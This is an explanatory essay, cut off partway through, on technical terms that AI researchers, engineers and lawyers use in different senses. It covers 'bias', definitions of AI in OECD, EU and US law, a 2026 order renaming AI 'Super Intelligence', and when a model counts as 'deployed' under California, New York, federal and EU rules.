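# Overloaded technical terms between AI researchers and policymakers

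## How one word comes to carry several technical meanings

An overloaded term is a word that two or more expert communities use with different technical meanings. Artificial intelligence (AI) has many of them. A machine learning researcher, a security engineer and a lawyer can all say *deployment*, *safety* or *evaluation* in the same meeting and mean different things, each using the word correctly by the habits of their own field. Linguists call it polysemy when a word has several related meanings. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) contrasts this with homonymy, where unrelated meanings share a form, as with the ball that people throw and the ball at which they dance. Related meanings cause more confusion because a sentence often makes good sense under either one.

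AI policy brings these communities together more than most subjects do, and they have not yet agreed on their vocabulary. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, lists harmonized terminology among the things AI security most needs, alongside technical standards and a deterrence strategy.

### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

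A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is a model together with the software, interface and tools through which people use it. Suppose a company trains a model that proposes drug doses, adds a screen for nurses and a link to patient records, and sells the resulting AI system to a hospital. The company is the developer because it trained the model (the nearest term in European Union (EU) law is "provider"). The hospital is the deployer, which in EU law means whoever uses an AI system under their own authority.

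In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues say they use "AI model" and "algorithm" interchangeably, and likewise "AI system" and "AI technology".

The kind of document a word appears in also matters. A statute binds everyone it covers, and courts settle disputes about its wording. A voluntary pledge, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, covers only those who sign it. Courts usually don't rule on what its words mean, so each signatory largely interprets them for itself. The labels for such documents are also ambiguous. Schwartz and colleagues added a footnote to explain that "guidance", in their publication, does not have its legal or regulatory sense.

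### Four ways of settling a meaning

Four specialists who inspect the hospital's dosing system would each start somewhere different.

To test a model that recommends doses, a machine learning researcher collects a few thousand cases with known correct doses and counts how often the model gets them right. Researchers in her field also tend to define terms by what they can measure. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee, et al., 2023) explains that machine learning experts gave *memorization* precise definitions that translate into metrics, roughly how far a model can generate outputs that closely resemble its training data. Likewise, an *objective* is a mathematical function that developers use in training, though *goal* has no agreed technical definition.

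For security engineers, "secure" has no definite meaning until they specify a threat model and a policy. The threat model describes the possible attackers, what they can do and what they are after, and the policy sets out who may do what. An engineer might then ask, for example, whether someone with a nurse's stolen password can change a dose.

The safety engineer lists hazards, the conditions that could lead to harm. She estimates how likely and how severe each harm is and compares the result with the risk the hospital will tolerate. An overdose counts equally whether it results from a mistyped body weight or from sabotage, so a dosing system could keep out every attacker in the threat model and still fail her review. Chinese engineers have one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Zhao (2026) argues in *Not All Anquan Is the Same* that the two differ in the source of harm, risk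 modelling, engineering evidence and allocation of responsibility.

A lawyer who needs to know what "medical device" means checks whether the relevant act defines it. Statutes rely on stipulative definitions, which are meanings that a law, contract or standard assigns to a word for its own purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that someone who stipulates a meaning makes no commitment to agree with earlier use. A legislature can therefore define "vehicle" to include boats within a particular statute. When a statute doesn't define a word, judges interpret it. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court held that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes because the law should follow the word's ordinary meaning, not its botanical one.

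### How the second meaning arrives

A field often gives an everyday word a narrower technical meaning, as machine learning did with *memorization* and *attention*, and law did long ago with *harm*. Sometimes it borrows another field's technical term, and sometimes a term's meaning shifts within a single field.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) made an early complaint from within machine learning about terms used with several meanings. *Deconvolution* formally means reversing a mathematical operation called convolution, but deep learning papers had come to use it for a different operation, so readers could no longer tell which one an author meant. Fairness researchers had used *disparate impact*, the name of a complex legal doctrine, for a simple equation about rates. Other words, such as *bias*, had become what Marvin Minsky called suitcase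 words, which carry many meanings. Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledged that their own papers had contributed to the problem. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) also argued that machine learning researchers were using terms from anti-discrimination law without a deeper understanding of their meaning.

People may miss these differences in meaning partly because they are bad at noticing such differences in general. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and also asked them to guess how many others out of 100 would agree. Participants gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, but two participants picked at random agreed only about half the time. Across most of the range, people expected roughly two thirds of others to agree with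 them, whatever the true share, even where almost nobody did. These were members of the public judging animals and politicians, not experts with definitions to hand, so the numbers don't carry over to a standards committee, though the overconfidence plausibly does. Cooper and colleagues saw something like it among specialists. Technologists and lawyers already knew that they meant different things by *privacy* and interpreted each other accordingly, while the confusions that took up their time came from words that one side had not realised were technical terms for the other.

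### A worked example: bias

In statistics, the bias of an estimator is its expected value minus the true value of the thing it estimates:

Bias = E[estimate] − true value

*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) mentions the standard classroom example of statistical bias, the variance of a sample. If half the values in a population are 0 and half are 2, the mean is 1 and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is also 1. Two values drawn at random are equally likely to be (0,0), (0,2), (2,0) or (2,2). The variances of these samples, each taken around the sample's own mean, are 0, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The estimator therefore has a bias of −0.5, which means that its average is 0.5 below the true variance and doesn't imply any injustice. Dividing the summed squares by one less than the sample size removes the bias, because the four results become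 0, 2, 2 and 0, which average 1.

In US law, bias concerns how people fare. Schwartz and colleagues describe two forms that the courts recognise. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably than similarly situated people because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact arises when a seemingly neutral rule has discriminatory effects.

A lender can have either kind of bias without the other. Imagine a bank with 200 applicants, 100 men and 100 women, with the same distribution of true default risk in both groups. The bank's model overestimates everyone's risk by 2 percentage points, so a 6% risk comes out as 8%. The bank lends to the 100 applicants with the lowest scores. The estimator is biased, but adding 2 points to every score doesn't change the order, so the same 50 men and 50 women get loans as they would with a perfect model.

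A credit union's model could be exactly right about every applicant, and so have zero statistical bias, while the credit union still discriminates. Suppose it approves men with a risk of up to 15% but women only up to 10%, so a man at 12% gets a loan and a woman at 12% does not. This is close to the plainest form of disparate treatment. The fault is in the approval rule, so testing the model alone would miss it, which is one practical reason to distinguish *model* from *system*. A single cutoff of 10% would end the unequal treatment, but outcomes could still be unequal. If 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women fall below the cutoff, women get half as many loans, even though the scores are accurate and the rule doesn't mention sex. Whether that is unlawful disparate impact depends on the statute and the lender's justification, and Schwartz and colleagues report that US courts and regulators have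 no uniform way to measure it.

Even careful writers can use "bias" ambiguously. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) usefully helps lawyers and judges separate the senses of the word, but it also describes all discriminatory bias as "necessarily statistical bias". The credit union is a counterexample if that phrase means the error of an estimator, but the claim holds if it means any measurable skew in outcomes, the looser sense that the paper's loaded dice illustration suggests.

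In machine learning, bias can also mean an assumption that a designer deliberately builds into a program so that it can learn from limited data. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) gives the example of a spam filter that may use only simple combinations of word frequencies. According to the calculations in *How to Shift Bias*, *statistical* bias is lowest when such an assumption is both strong and correct. An engineer who tells a legislative committee that no model can learn without bias is therefore right, but will probably alarm its members.

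### What goes wrong

Two groups can agree on a sentence without noticing that they mean different things by it. At the workshop that Cooper and colleagues describe, technologists used *pre-training* for an early, general-purpose phase of training, while legal scholars took it to mean the preparation of data before any training began. Both groups could have supported a rule about what a company must do "before pre-training" while having different deadlines in mind. The word *explanation* can lead to similar false agreement. Computer scientists and lawyers both want AI systems to give explanations so that people can contest decisions, but *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability* (2024) recounts that lawyers who worked with an explainable AI tool expected citations and relevant facts to back up its conclusions.

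A word with several meanings can also create false disagreement. An illustrator complains that an image generator has memorized her style. An engineer replies that it has not, because in his field memorization means close reproduction of training data, and a style is not a piece of data. Both may be right. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) blames competing definitions for "needless arguments" of this sort across disciplines. The argument wastes time and leaves the illustrator's actual grievance, that the generator can imitate her, unanswered.

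A mismatch can also leave a gap in a rule's scope. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes engineers and lawyers who worked on the traffic rule about keeping a safe distance from other vehicles. An engineer may train the car's perception software only on images of wheeled vehicles, while a lawyer may assume that a vehicle need not have wheels. The legal duty then still applies behind a tracked snow groomer, but the software may not recognise the groomer as something to keep a distance from. The gap can also start during drafting. In Marketplace's *The hidden meanings of the AI industry's favorite words* (2024), the journalist Karen Hao worried that companies' own definitions would end up in the regulations meant to hold them to account.

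A finding can also be misreported when it is accurate in the researchers' sense of a term but false in the sense readers understand. Lipton and Steinhardt's example was a 2017 claim of "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer. The classifier had low error on test images that resembled its training images, but a working dermatologist has the different task of treating a wide variety of patients in changing circumstances. They also thought that the borrowed legal names for fairness equations left policymakers misinformed about how easily engineers could build ethical requirements into software. Somerville and Hassol had described the same problem in climate science in Physics Today (2011), listing words that the public understands differently from scientists. A "positive trend" sounds like good news, an "error" like a blunder, and "bias" like a political motive.

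### Misunderstanding, disagreement or evasion

A disagreement over a word may be a misunderstanding or a real dispute, or one side may be using the word's ambiguity to avoid stating its position clearly. Two questions help to tell these cases apart.

One question is whether the dispute would survive if both sides replaced the word with a full description. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls this the method of elimination. The parties stop using the term and look for a sentence they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. Suppose a regulator tells the credit union that its lending system is biased, and the credit union's statistician denies it. Without the word "biased", the regulator says that women at 12% risk are refused while men at 12% are approved, and the statistician says that the risk estimates are correct on average. Each can accept the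 other's sentence, so up to this point they have only misunderstood each other. But if they go on to discuss the single cutoff, and differ over whether a lender may use an accurate score that leaves women with half as many loans, rewording won't settle the matter, because they disagree about what lenders owe to applicants. Many disputes are a mixture, and Chalmers allows for ones that are only partly verbal.

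The other question is whether the speaker knew what the regulator meant. The reply was an honest mistake if the statistician didn't realize the regulator was asking about treatment, but an evasion if the credit union's spokesman understood the question and chose the statistical sense because it let him say no. Evidence of what a speaker knew is often indirect, such as an internal policy that uses the word in the regulator's sense or a published vocabulary that the company helped to write. In LaCroix and colleagues' account of deliberate double meanings, a use can count as strategic if its misleading effect was foreseeable, even if the speaker sincerely held one interpretation. That lower standard suits a study of institutions, but knowledge seems the fairer requirement for accusing a particular company of evasion.

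The same procedure exposes false agreement, which Chalmers treats as the converse of a verbal dispute. If each side replaces the shared word with its own description and they no longer agree, the agreement was false. The procedure doesn't work for words so basic that nothing simpler can replace them, and "unfair" may be close to being one. More important for policy, a purely verbal dispute can still matter a great deal, because statutes, contracts and promises attach consequences to words. The importer and the tax collector in *Nix v. Hedden* could have agreed on every fact about the tomato, and the tax would still have depended on whether it counted as a vegetable.

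## What counts as artificial intelligence or superintelligence

Laws about AI depend on how they define AI, much as the tariff depended on the word "vegetable". AI developers have tended to define the term differently from policymakers, and the US government has also had its own name for the technology since September 2026.

### How researchers and policy documents define AI

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compared researchers' and policymakers' definitions using a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. The scheme sorts definitions by whether they concern thinking or behaviour, and by whether they use humans or an ideal of rationality as the standard. The Alan Turing Institute's definition, making computers do "things that require intelligence when done by humans", concerns behaviour and uses the human standard. A European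 Commission definition also concerned behaviour, but a program could meet it by analysing its environment and acting to achieve specific goals, even if it did so very differently from a person.

The team surveyed 98 AI researchers in May 2019 and 86 in July, reaching them through mailing lists. The first group was asked whether six technologies were AI. 93% said the voice assistant Siri was, 80% said so for automated licence-plate readers, 74% for software that compares faces with police booking photos, 60% for the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and 11% for an infrared camera. Nobody considered binoculars AI. Eighteen people in this group also wrote their own definitions, 72% of which used the ideal yardstick. In the second survey, researchers chose between four ready-made definitions, and 65% picked one that used the ideal yardstick.

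The team also examined policy documents, using 40 in English from an international inventory of AI ethics guidelines. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the others, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. A cruder check had a similar result, with the word "human" appearing in 62% of the documents' definitions and 28% of the researchers'.

The 72% figure is weak evidence because it comes from only 18 people, and the two coders at first agreed on just 56% of the classifications. The second survey is better, but a third of the researchers in it still preferred a human comparison, so the two groups differ only in tendency. The documents are a poor sample of legislators' views because they came from companies and campaign groups as well as governments.

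The study also reflects the technology of 2019. Krafft and colleagues worried that definitions based on human likeness fit hypothetical future technology and would draw regulators' attention away from software already in use. General-purpose models now do much of what those definitions describe. The definitions still fit licence-plate readers badly, though, and people whose plates are scanned may care more about those systems than about chatbots. Legislators have meanwhile moved towards the researchers' kind of definition, as the American and European laws below show.

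### When the definition decides who must comply

Three members of the team had earlier studied surveillance technology in Seattle and found that city employees did not regard licence-plate readers or booking-photo software as AI. If the city had told its departments to register every AI system they used, employees could have left out both tools in good faith, although most of the researchers in the survey would have included them.

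New York City's Local Law 49 of 2018 set up a task force on the automated decision systems that city agencies use. It defined these as computerised implementations of algorithms that make decisions or help to make them, which, taken literally, includes a spreadsheet formula. City officials worried that agencies would have to account for every calculator, while critics feared that a narrower definition would let agencies leave out important tools. This argument took up much of the task force's 18 months. Members also complained that the city had not given them a list of the systems in use, so they had to debate the definition without knowing which systems it would cover. The task force's November 2019 report made general recommendations but did not include an inventory of systems.

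A 2022 city law requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, but exempts some basic computerised processes by name, including calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets. This spares agencies a lot of pointless paperwork, but an office that ranks housing applicants in a spreadsheet may be tempted to argue that it has nothing to report.

How broad a definition should be depends on the duty attached to it. If agencies only have to list each system in a public register, accidentally covering a few spreadsheets creates little extra work. If every covered system needs an outside audit, the same breadth would be expensive, and in a law that bans something it could be absurd. The New York task force had to discuss the definition before anyone had decided what duties would come with it, which is probably one reason the discussion went badly.

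### The OECD and EU definitions

Krafft and colleagues recommended a definition that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted in 2019. It describes an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives, and so influence real or virtual environments. They liked it because it clearly covers existing technology, such as licence-plate readers, and specifies that people set the objectives. The US Congress put almost the same sentence into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

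The OECD revised its definition in 2023. It added "content" to the list of outputs, which covers text and image generators, and replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives" because a system can learn unstated goals from its training data. The EU AI Act of 2024 closely follows the revised version. In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines that divide the Act's definition into seven elements.

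| Wording in the EU AI Act | How the Commission reads it |
|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | The system runs on hardware and software. Practically every program passes. |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | The system has some independence from human involvement. A person may type in the input, provided the system produces the output by itself. |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | The system can go on learning while in use. The word "may" makes this optional. |
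| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Developers can program the goals directly, or the goals can follow from the training data and the system's behaviour. |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | The system derives its outputs by techniques such as machine learning or reasoning from encoded knowledge. This is the main test. |
| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | These four kinds of output are examples, and ordinary software produces some of them too. |
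| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | The outputs have an effect, whether on a robot arm or on a data flow. |

Most ordinary software would pass six of the seven, so whether it counts as AI depends mostly on the word "infers". A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, adds that the definition should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons" for carrying out operations automatically. Yet the same recital includes systems that reason from knowledge encoded by people. The Commission's example is an older type of medical program, in which developers record what doctors know and an inference engine draws conclusions about a new patient. A program built on human-written rules is therefore covered if it reasons with them but not if it merely executes them, and engineers could argue at length about where executing ends and reasoning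 begins.

The Commission also lists software it considers too simple to count as AI, including basic data processing, chess programs that search for moves with classical methods, and forecasts that just repeat an average. These guidelines don't bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The definition doesn't depend on a system's size or power, unlike the computing thresholds some laws use to identify frontier models.

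### Two borderline programs

Imagine a housing office that wants to predict how long families will need temporary rooms. An official puts 200 past cases into a spreadsheet, with the number of children in one column and the weeks of stay in another, and asks for a linear regression, the straight line that fits the cases best. The result is:

weeks = 6 + 3 × children

A family with four children gets a forecast of 18 weeks (6 weeks plus 3 per child), and the office reserves a room accordingly. The spreadsheet derived the 6 and the 3 from data rather than from numbers someone typed in, which is about the simplest form of machine learning.

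The program makes a prediction for a human-defined objective, and the prediction affects who sleeps where, so the program fits the OECD's 2019 definition. It seems to fit the EU's too, because it worked out from its input how to generate the output. But the European Commission's guidelines mention linear and logistic regression among the established methods that remain outside the EU definition, on the ground that they don't go beyond basic data processing. This passage can be read as exempting either all regression or only programs that use it to speed up a mathematical optimisation.

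The difference could matter a great deal to banks. The Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI, and lenders have used logistic regression to do this for decades. On the generous interpretation, a bank using logistic regression could refuse the same applicants as a competitor using a neural network, yet avoid the duties the competitor has to meet. That would be strange, because the Act's risk categories mostly depend on what a system is used for. The narrower interpretation therefore seems sounder, though the text of the guidelines hardly requires it.

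A benefits calculator might assign €400 a month to a household with a monthly income below €1,500, plus €120 for each child. Officials wrote every rule and the program only applies them, so under the recital it is not an AI system. But the OECD's 2019 definition arguably covers it, since the program makes decisions for objectives that humans set, and New York's 2018 definition certainly covered it.

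The American statute is harder to apply. Its first sentence would cover the calculator, but another sentence describes AI systems as perceiving environments, automatically abstracting those perceptions into models and using the models to formulate options. The regression does something like this if one reads "perceive" loosely. The calculator probably falls outside the definition because it has no model to infer from.

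Suppose a programmer then types 12 instead of 120. The family loses €324 a month, whether or not the software was AI. They may still have other legal protections, such as the right to appeal or the EU's data protection rules on fully automated decisions, which do not require that AI be involved. If the office replaced the calculator with a model trained on thousands of its past decisions, the model would be an AI system under the Act, even if every household's payment stayed the same. Two programs can thus behave identically but differ in legal status because their developers built them differently. This is defensible, because an official can read the calculator's rules and find the missing zero, while the trained model may be much harder to check. But a regulator learns more from such a definition about how a program works than about how much harm it can do.

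### The "Super Intelligence" order

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that AI needed a new name (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 29 September, Trump signed the order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which mentions no consultation besides the poll. A White House accord with AI companies from the same day also uses the new name in its title.

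The order applies to the whole executive branch. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a clause saying that agencies also "will not acknowledge" the old terms where the rule applies. Statutes keep their wording, and agencies need not rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants. The law firm Wiley points out in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order does not change which technologies federal law covers. The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever the 2020 statute calls artificial intelligence.

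The sentence that Krafft and colleagues admired because it covers mundane software is now, almost word for word, part of the US government's definition of Super Intelligence (SI). A federal agency that used the housing office's regression, a straight line fitted to 200 points, would probably have to describe it as SI.

The administration has given several reasons for the change. Trump told the UN that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The White House argued in its fact sheet that the old name implies tools that only copy human thinking. In the order, it said that today's frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. In early December Trump called the new term "much more accurate", but said the technology "might be too super" at times and that some care was needed.

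The White House's argument for a grander name is about frontier systems, but the order gives that name to everything in the statute, including licence-plate readers. If the capabilities of the best models justify the new name, they justify it only for those models. The argument still has some merit, because the existing name is old and has never marked out a stable set of programs. John McCarthy introduced "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop, long before today's systems existed. He is supposed to have complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", a remark that Krafft and colleagues repeat. The order also does little direct legal harm, because the definition stays the same.

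### What researchers mean by superintelligence

The larger objection is that "superintelligence" already had another meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the plan as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Companies' definitions vary, but Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the industry typically uses the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, used it in this sense when he wrote that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people in every field. Under the order's definition, Wang's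 warning would apply to Siri. The established meaning also explains why some experts consider the term "more aspirational than accurate" for AI in general, as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

By 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were introducing a bill in Congress to ban artificial superintelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the term in yet another way, as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that developers could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people across a broad range is a much lower standard than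 greatly exceeding them in nearly everything, and a prosecutor might argue that some frontier models of 2026 already meet it. The bill provides for up to 20 years in prison, so a developer would want to know which tasks count and which humans the AI is compared with.

A voter who hears that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and that the Department of Energy is funding Super Intelligence for science, could reasonably conclude that the senator wants to stop the department's research. Chalmers's method of elimination resolves the confusion. The department is funding projects such as an AI tool for reasoning about what lies underground, while Sanders wants to prohibit systems that rival people in all areas, so someone could support both the funding and the ban. But the method only helps people who suspect that the word has two meanings, and press releases, unlike statutes, rarely include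 definitions.

Spelling is supposed to distinguish the two terms in writing, since the order uses two capitalised words and the industry usually uses one word in lower case. The distinction disappears in speech and has hardly survived in print. Giella at one point describes Trump as replacing AI with "superintelligence". The summary above Dickey's *AI by any other name?* (2026), an analysis for privacy professionals, does the same, although the analysis itself uses "super intelligence".

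Dickey worries that organisations will now have to manage two vocabularies. A company that sells software to a federal agency may find "SI" in the agency's guidance and "AI" in the contract, in state law and in its own policies. The terms will often refer to the same systems, but not necessarily in every context. Wiley likewise sees possible problems if federal terminology diverges from international standards and corporate compliance programmes. Governor Gavin Newsom of California added to the split by ordering his agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress will reserve "SI" for frontier models near or past the "high bar" of superintelligence, which would roughly preserve the researchers' meaning.

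Within the executive branch the switch has been inconsistent. On 8 October Trump declared anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but the White House was still using the term, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026). In December Giella found that officials were mostly complying but that the vocabulary was still mixed. The State Department called its Pax Silica initiative a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but used "AI" four times later on the same page. Half of the 12 Office of Science projects in an Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their names or descriptions.

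These examples are evidence of inconsistent wording more than of misunderstanding. Inside the Suits notes that the order sets no deadline for websites to change, and officials who mix the two labels probably know that both refer to the same technology. No agency in these examples misapplied a rule, and no company misread a contract. The people most likely to be misled are outside the government, where "superintelligence" still has its older meaning.

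The order set one deadline, giving Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and say whether it should change the statutory definition of AI. In early December it was still unclear whether he had done so. His draft was to go to the President, who need not publish it, so the lack of a published draft does not show that he missed the deadline. The proposed definition could matter more than the renaming has. Federal law would keep its current scope if Congress only changed the name, but if Congress replaced the current definition with one based on what frontier systems can do, every provision that relies on the current definition would narrow to match. Wiley expects the related provisions to include those behind NIST's work on AI standards and federal research funding, which could then exclude ordinary software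 such as licence-plate readers.

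## What deployment means in law

For an engineer, deploying a model means connecting it to the software and data it needs and putting it to use. The people who then rely on its output may be customers or the developer's own staff. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes an international scientific report that lists "internal deployment for use by the system's developer" as one form of deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) separates development from internal deployment at the point where a system starts doing useful work inside the company that built it.

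This internal stage lasted six months for GPT-4, as Pistillo notes, and a company may decide never to release a model. Yet most legal duties on developers start when a model reaches somebody outside the company. Legislators describe that event in several ways, and a small difference in wording can change when a duty starts by months.

Suppose a Californian developer finishes training a model on day 0. On day 10 its engineers in San Francisco, New York and Dublin start using the model in a coding assistant that can read and change the company's software. On day 60 an outside testing firm gets access over the internet. On day 180 the company puts a free version, labelled "experimental", on its website for anyone in the United States or the EU. On day 210 it makes the model generally available. The developer earns more than $500 million a year, and training the model took enough computing power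 to meet every threshold in the laws below. An engineer would say the company deployed the model on day 10.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Under the act, a developer deploys a frontier model by giving it to a third party who can then use, change or copy it, or combine it with other programs (AGORA's online copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Access does not count as deployment if the developer gives it "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

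Day 10 does not meet this definition because employees are not a third party. The testing firm on day 60 is a third party, but it is evaluating the model, so the exception applies. On day 180, members of the public get the model for their own use, which should count as deployment. The company could argue that deployment waits until day 210 because its main aim on day 180 was to see how the model behaves with real users, which is a kind of evaluation. This argument is weak when anyone can use the model for ordinary work, but it is not absurd, since the statute gives no test for a primary purpose and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has already prompted a similar dispute about a voluntary pledge.

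A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model. The report gives the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. If deployment falls on day 180, the public may first see this report 170 days after the staff began working with the model.

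The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, now law, uses the same definition word for word. The version that passed in June 2025, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), instead defined deploying as "to use a frontier model" or to make it foreseeably available to others. It exempted training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law. A company lawyer who drafted contracts with the model on day 10 would have been deploying it. Read literally, the definition also covered an engineer who used the model to build its successor, because the exception for development applied only to the model itself, while the one for evaluation extended to other models. The company would have needed a published safety protocol and working safeguards by day 10. It could not have let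 staff use the model in these ways if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought New York's law closer to California's, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. It removed "to use" from the definition, and the date of deployment moved from day 10 to day 180.

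A similar rule had already failed in California. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have barred a developer from using a covered model for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the California Legislature's summary. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and set up a working group to reconsider the issue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Legislators in both states had tried to hold a developer's own use to the same standard as release, and neither attempt survived. The rule on own use was one provision among many, so it may not have been the reason.

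### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would define deployment as releasing a system, selling it or otherwise giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". The bill has no exception for testers, so the model would count as deployed on day 60. Even giving government testers the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), which the bill would require on request, would seem to count as deployment.

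The phrase about "custody" presumably describes the people who get access, not the system, but a court would have to interpret it that way. Most customers use a commercial model over the internet while it stays on servers the developer controls. If the system had to leave the developer's custody, an ordinary chatbot would never count as deployed, and the sponsors can hardly have meant that.

Nobody could deploy a system without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The duty to take part would begin well before deployment, because it would cover anyone who develops such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including by taking steps towards a training run. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

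### Europe's two triggers

Under the EU AI Act, a developer's duties begin with "placing on the market" or "putting into service", two terms from product law, rather than with deployment. Developers place a system or model on the market when they first supply it for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. Putting into service applies only to systems and means supplying one to a deployer for first use or "for own use in the Union".

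The EU Act's term "deployer" adds to the confusion. In California a developer deploys a model by giving a hospital access to it, but in Europe the hospital is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. If a contract obliged "the party deploying the model" to publish a risk report, a lawyer thinking of SB 53 would expect the developer to publish it, while one thinking of the EU Act would expect the hospital to. New York's law would not oblige the hospital to do anything. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers.

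The European Commission interprets these terms in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its *General FAQ* on the guidelines counts a model's first availability in the Union as placing on the market, whether people reach it through an app, a download or a programming interface. The "experimental" label therefore makes no difference on day 180. Day 10 is a harder case, and Pistillo argues that the Act may already apply then.

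| Rule | Day the model counts as deployed | What the developer must do by then |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' usage | 10 | Nothing |
| RAISE Act as first passed in 2025 | 10, unless staff only develop or evaluate the model | Publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place, and hold the model back if the risk is unreasonable |
| Federal bill | 60 | Take part in the government's testing programme |
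| SB 53 | 180, or 210 if the "experimental" version counts as evaluation | Publish a transparency report with summaries of risk assessments |
| RAISE Act as amended | Same as SB 53 | Publish the same report |
| EU AI Act, putting a system into service | 10, on Pistillo's interpretation | Depends on what the system is for |
| EU AI Act, placing a general-purpose model on the market | 180 at the latest; 10 if staff use already counts | Prepare technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content; for models with systemic risk, also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report incidents and secure the model |

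A developer may have filings due before deployment, which is day 0 in the table. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. In the EU, developers must notify regulators within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold for systemic risk.

### Four routes to internal deployment in the EU

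The EU AI Act never mentions internal deployment by name. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds four phrases in the Act's article on scope that might cover it, though he treats the question as open.

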